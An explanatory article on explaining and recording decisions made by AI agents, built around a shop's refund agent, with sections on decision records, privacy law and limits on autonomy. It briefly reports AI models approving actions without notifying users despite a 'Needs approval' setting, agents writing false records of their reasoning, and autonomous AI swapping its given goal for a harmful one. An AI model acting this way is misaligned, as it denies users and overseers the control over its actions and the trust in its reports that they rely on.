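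Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate this activity into readable text, and reports finding an internal workspace with content that does not appear in the model's output. According to the company, such methods make it easier to detect dishonest reasoning. But a model generates the translation too, so a shop would need evidence that it was accurate before using it to tell a customer why she got €40.

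### What a record should contain

If the shop cannot fully explain the agent, it can at least keep better records. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes ten questions that the record of a decision should answer, so that a reader can explain the result, know its limits, repeat the decision and challenge it. In paraphrase, with possible answers for the kettle:

| Question | The shop's answer |
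|---|---|
| What did someone claim? | The customer says the kettle is faulty and wants €80 |
| Why was the answer not obvious? | The policy says only "where appropriate" after 30 days |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Her message, the order and three earlier refunds |
| Who or what decided? | The agent, with no approval by staff |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | The rule on late refunds; earlier refunds reduced the amount |
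| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | €40, for this order only |
| What does the result not establish? | That the kettle works, or that she has abused the policy |
| What must remain true? | That the earlier refunds were really hers |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | The inputs are available, but another run may give a different result |
| How can she challenge it? | By writing to a named member of staff |

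The question about what a result does not establish matters when agents read each other's records, because another agent could take "reduced refund because of history" to mean suspected fraud and refuse the customer's next order. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, want every handoff between agents recorded in a chain from the original data to the action and its effects.

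Existing records fall well short of this. Brandes applied the ten questions to the format of the EU's public database of platform decisions and found that the format covers four fully, two partly and four not at all. Of 25 real statements, 18 had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the initial grading, which Brandes then checked.

A complete record can also be false. If the agent fills in the table, its answer about the rule is no more reliable than the rest of its written reasoning. Brandes points out that checking the record alone cannot distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form. Some entries need outside confirmation. The payment company can confirm the €40, for instance, but no outside source can confirm why the agent chose that amount.

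A record that marks an action as "approved" can mislead readers about who approved it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Claude was set to "Needs approval", a language model sometimes approved an action, such as creating a draft email, without notifying the user. A record should therefore name the person or program that approved the action.

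### Do the existing rules fit agents?

European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone only if they significantly affect someone. A decision about half the price of a kettle probably doesn't qualify, however many smaller decisions the agent made along the way. Hiring does, but it may be hard to tell which step was the decision. Suppose an employer's agent receives 300 applications, searches for each applicant online, drops 200 of them and ranks the remaining 100 for a manager. The agent's filtering was the decision for the 200 it dropped, even if the employer thinks of it as preparation. Those applicants could ask for the procedure and principles that the agent actually applied, and the employer might have only the agent's written reasoning to offer.

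In *The ADM moment*, a November 2026 article for privacy professionals, Min argues that privacy law suits agents better than AI-specific laws do. On this view, AI laws check a system as it enters the market, while privacy law applies each time someone processes personal data. This is an advantage with agents, because an agent may start searching for information that nobody expected it to seek when the employer bought it. But a law that applies at every step may not require a record of each one. It is also harder to give advance notice, as California's rules require, when the agent has not yet chosen its steps.

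Min also argues that if human oversight exists to prevent mistakes, the case for it weakens as AI becomes more accurate than people. Min thinks the rights in privacy law are more durable because they are based on self-determination.

### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

Some researchers want a permanent limit on how much AI may decide. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) accept AI that pursues goals people have set and adapts when its surroundings change. They object to AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, partly because it could replace the goal people gave it with a harmful one. They oppose lifting this limit after some years because they think some of their arguments will always hold.

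Others have argued for full autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Liu and colleagues, but object that it builds on existing machine-learning methods and so shares their weaknesses. Feng and colleagues, who are less absolute, think the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they can imagine exceptions, such as a closed test environment, or material so complex that a person who stepped in would add errors the agent would have avoided.

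The refund agent stays within the limit that Adewumi and colleagues propose, because the shop set its goal. But if the agent counts earlier refunds against everyone who claims late, it has made a rule for all the shop's customers, much as Colorado's programmers made rules for people on benefits.
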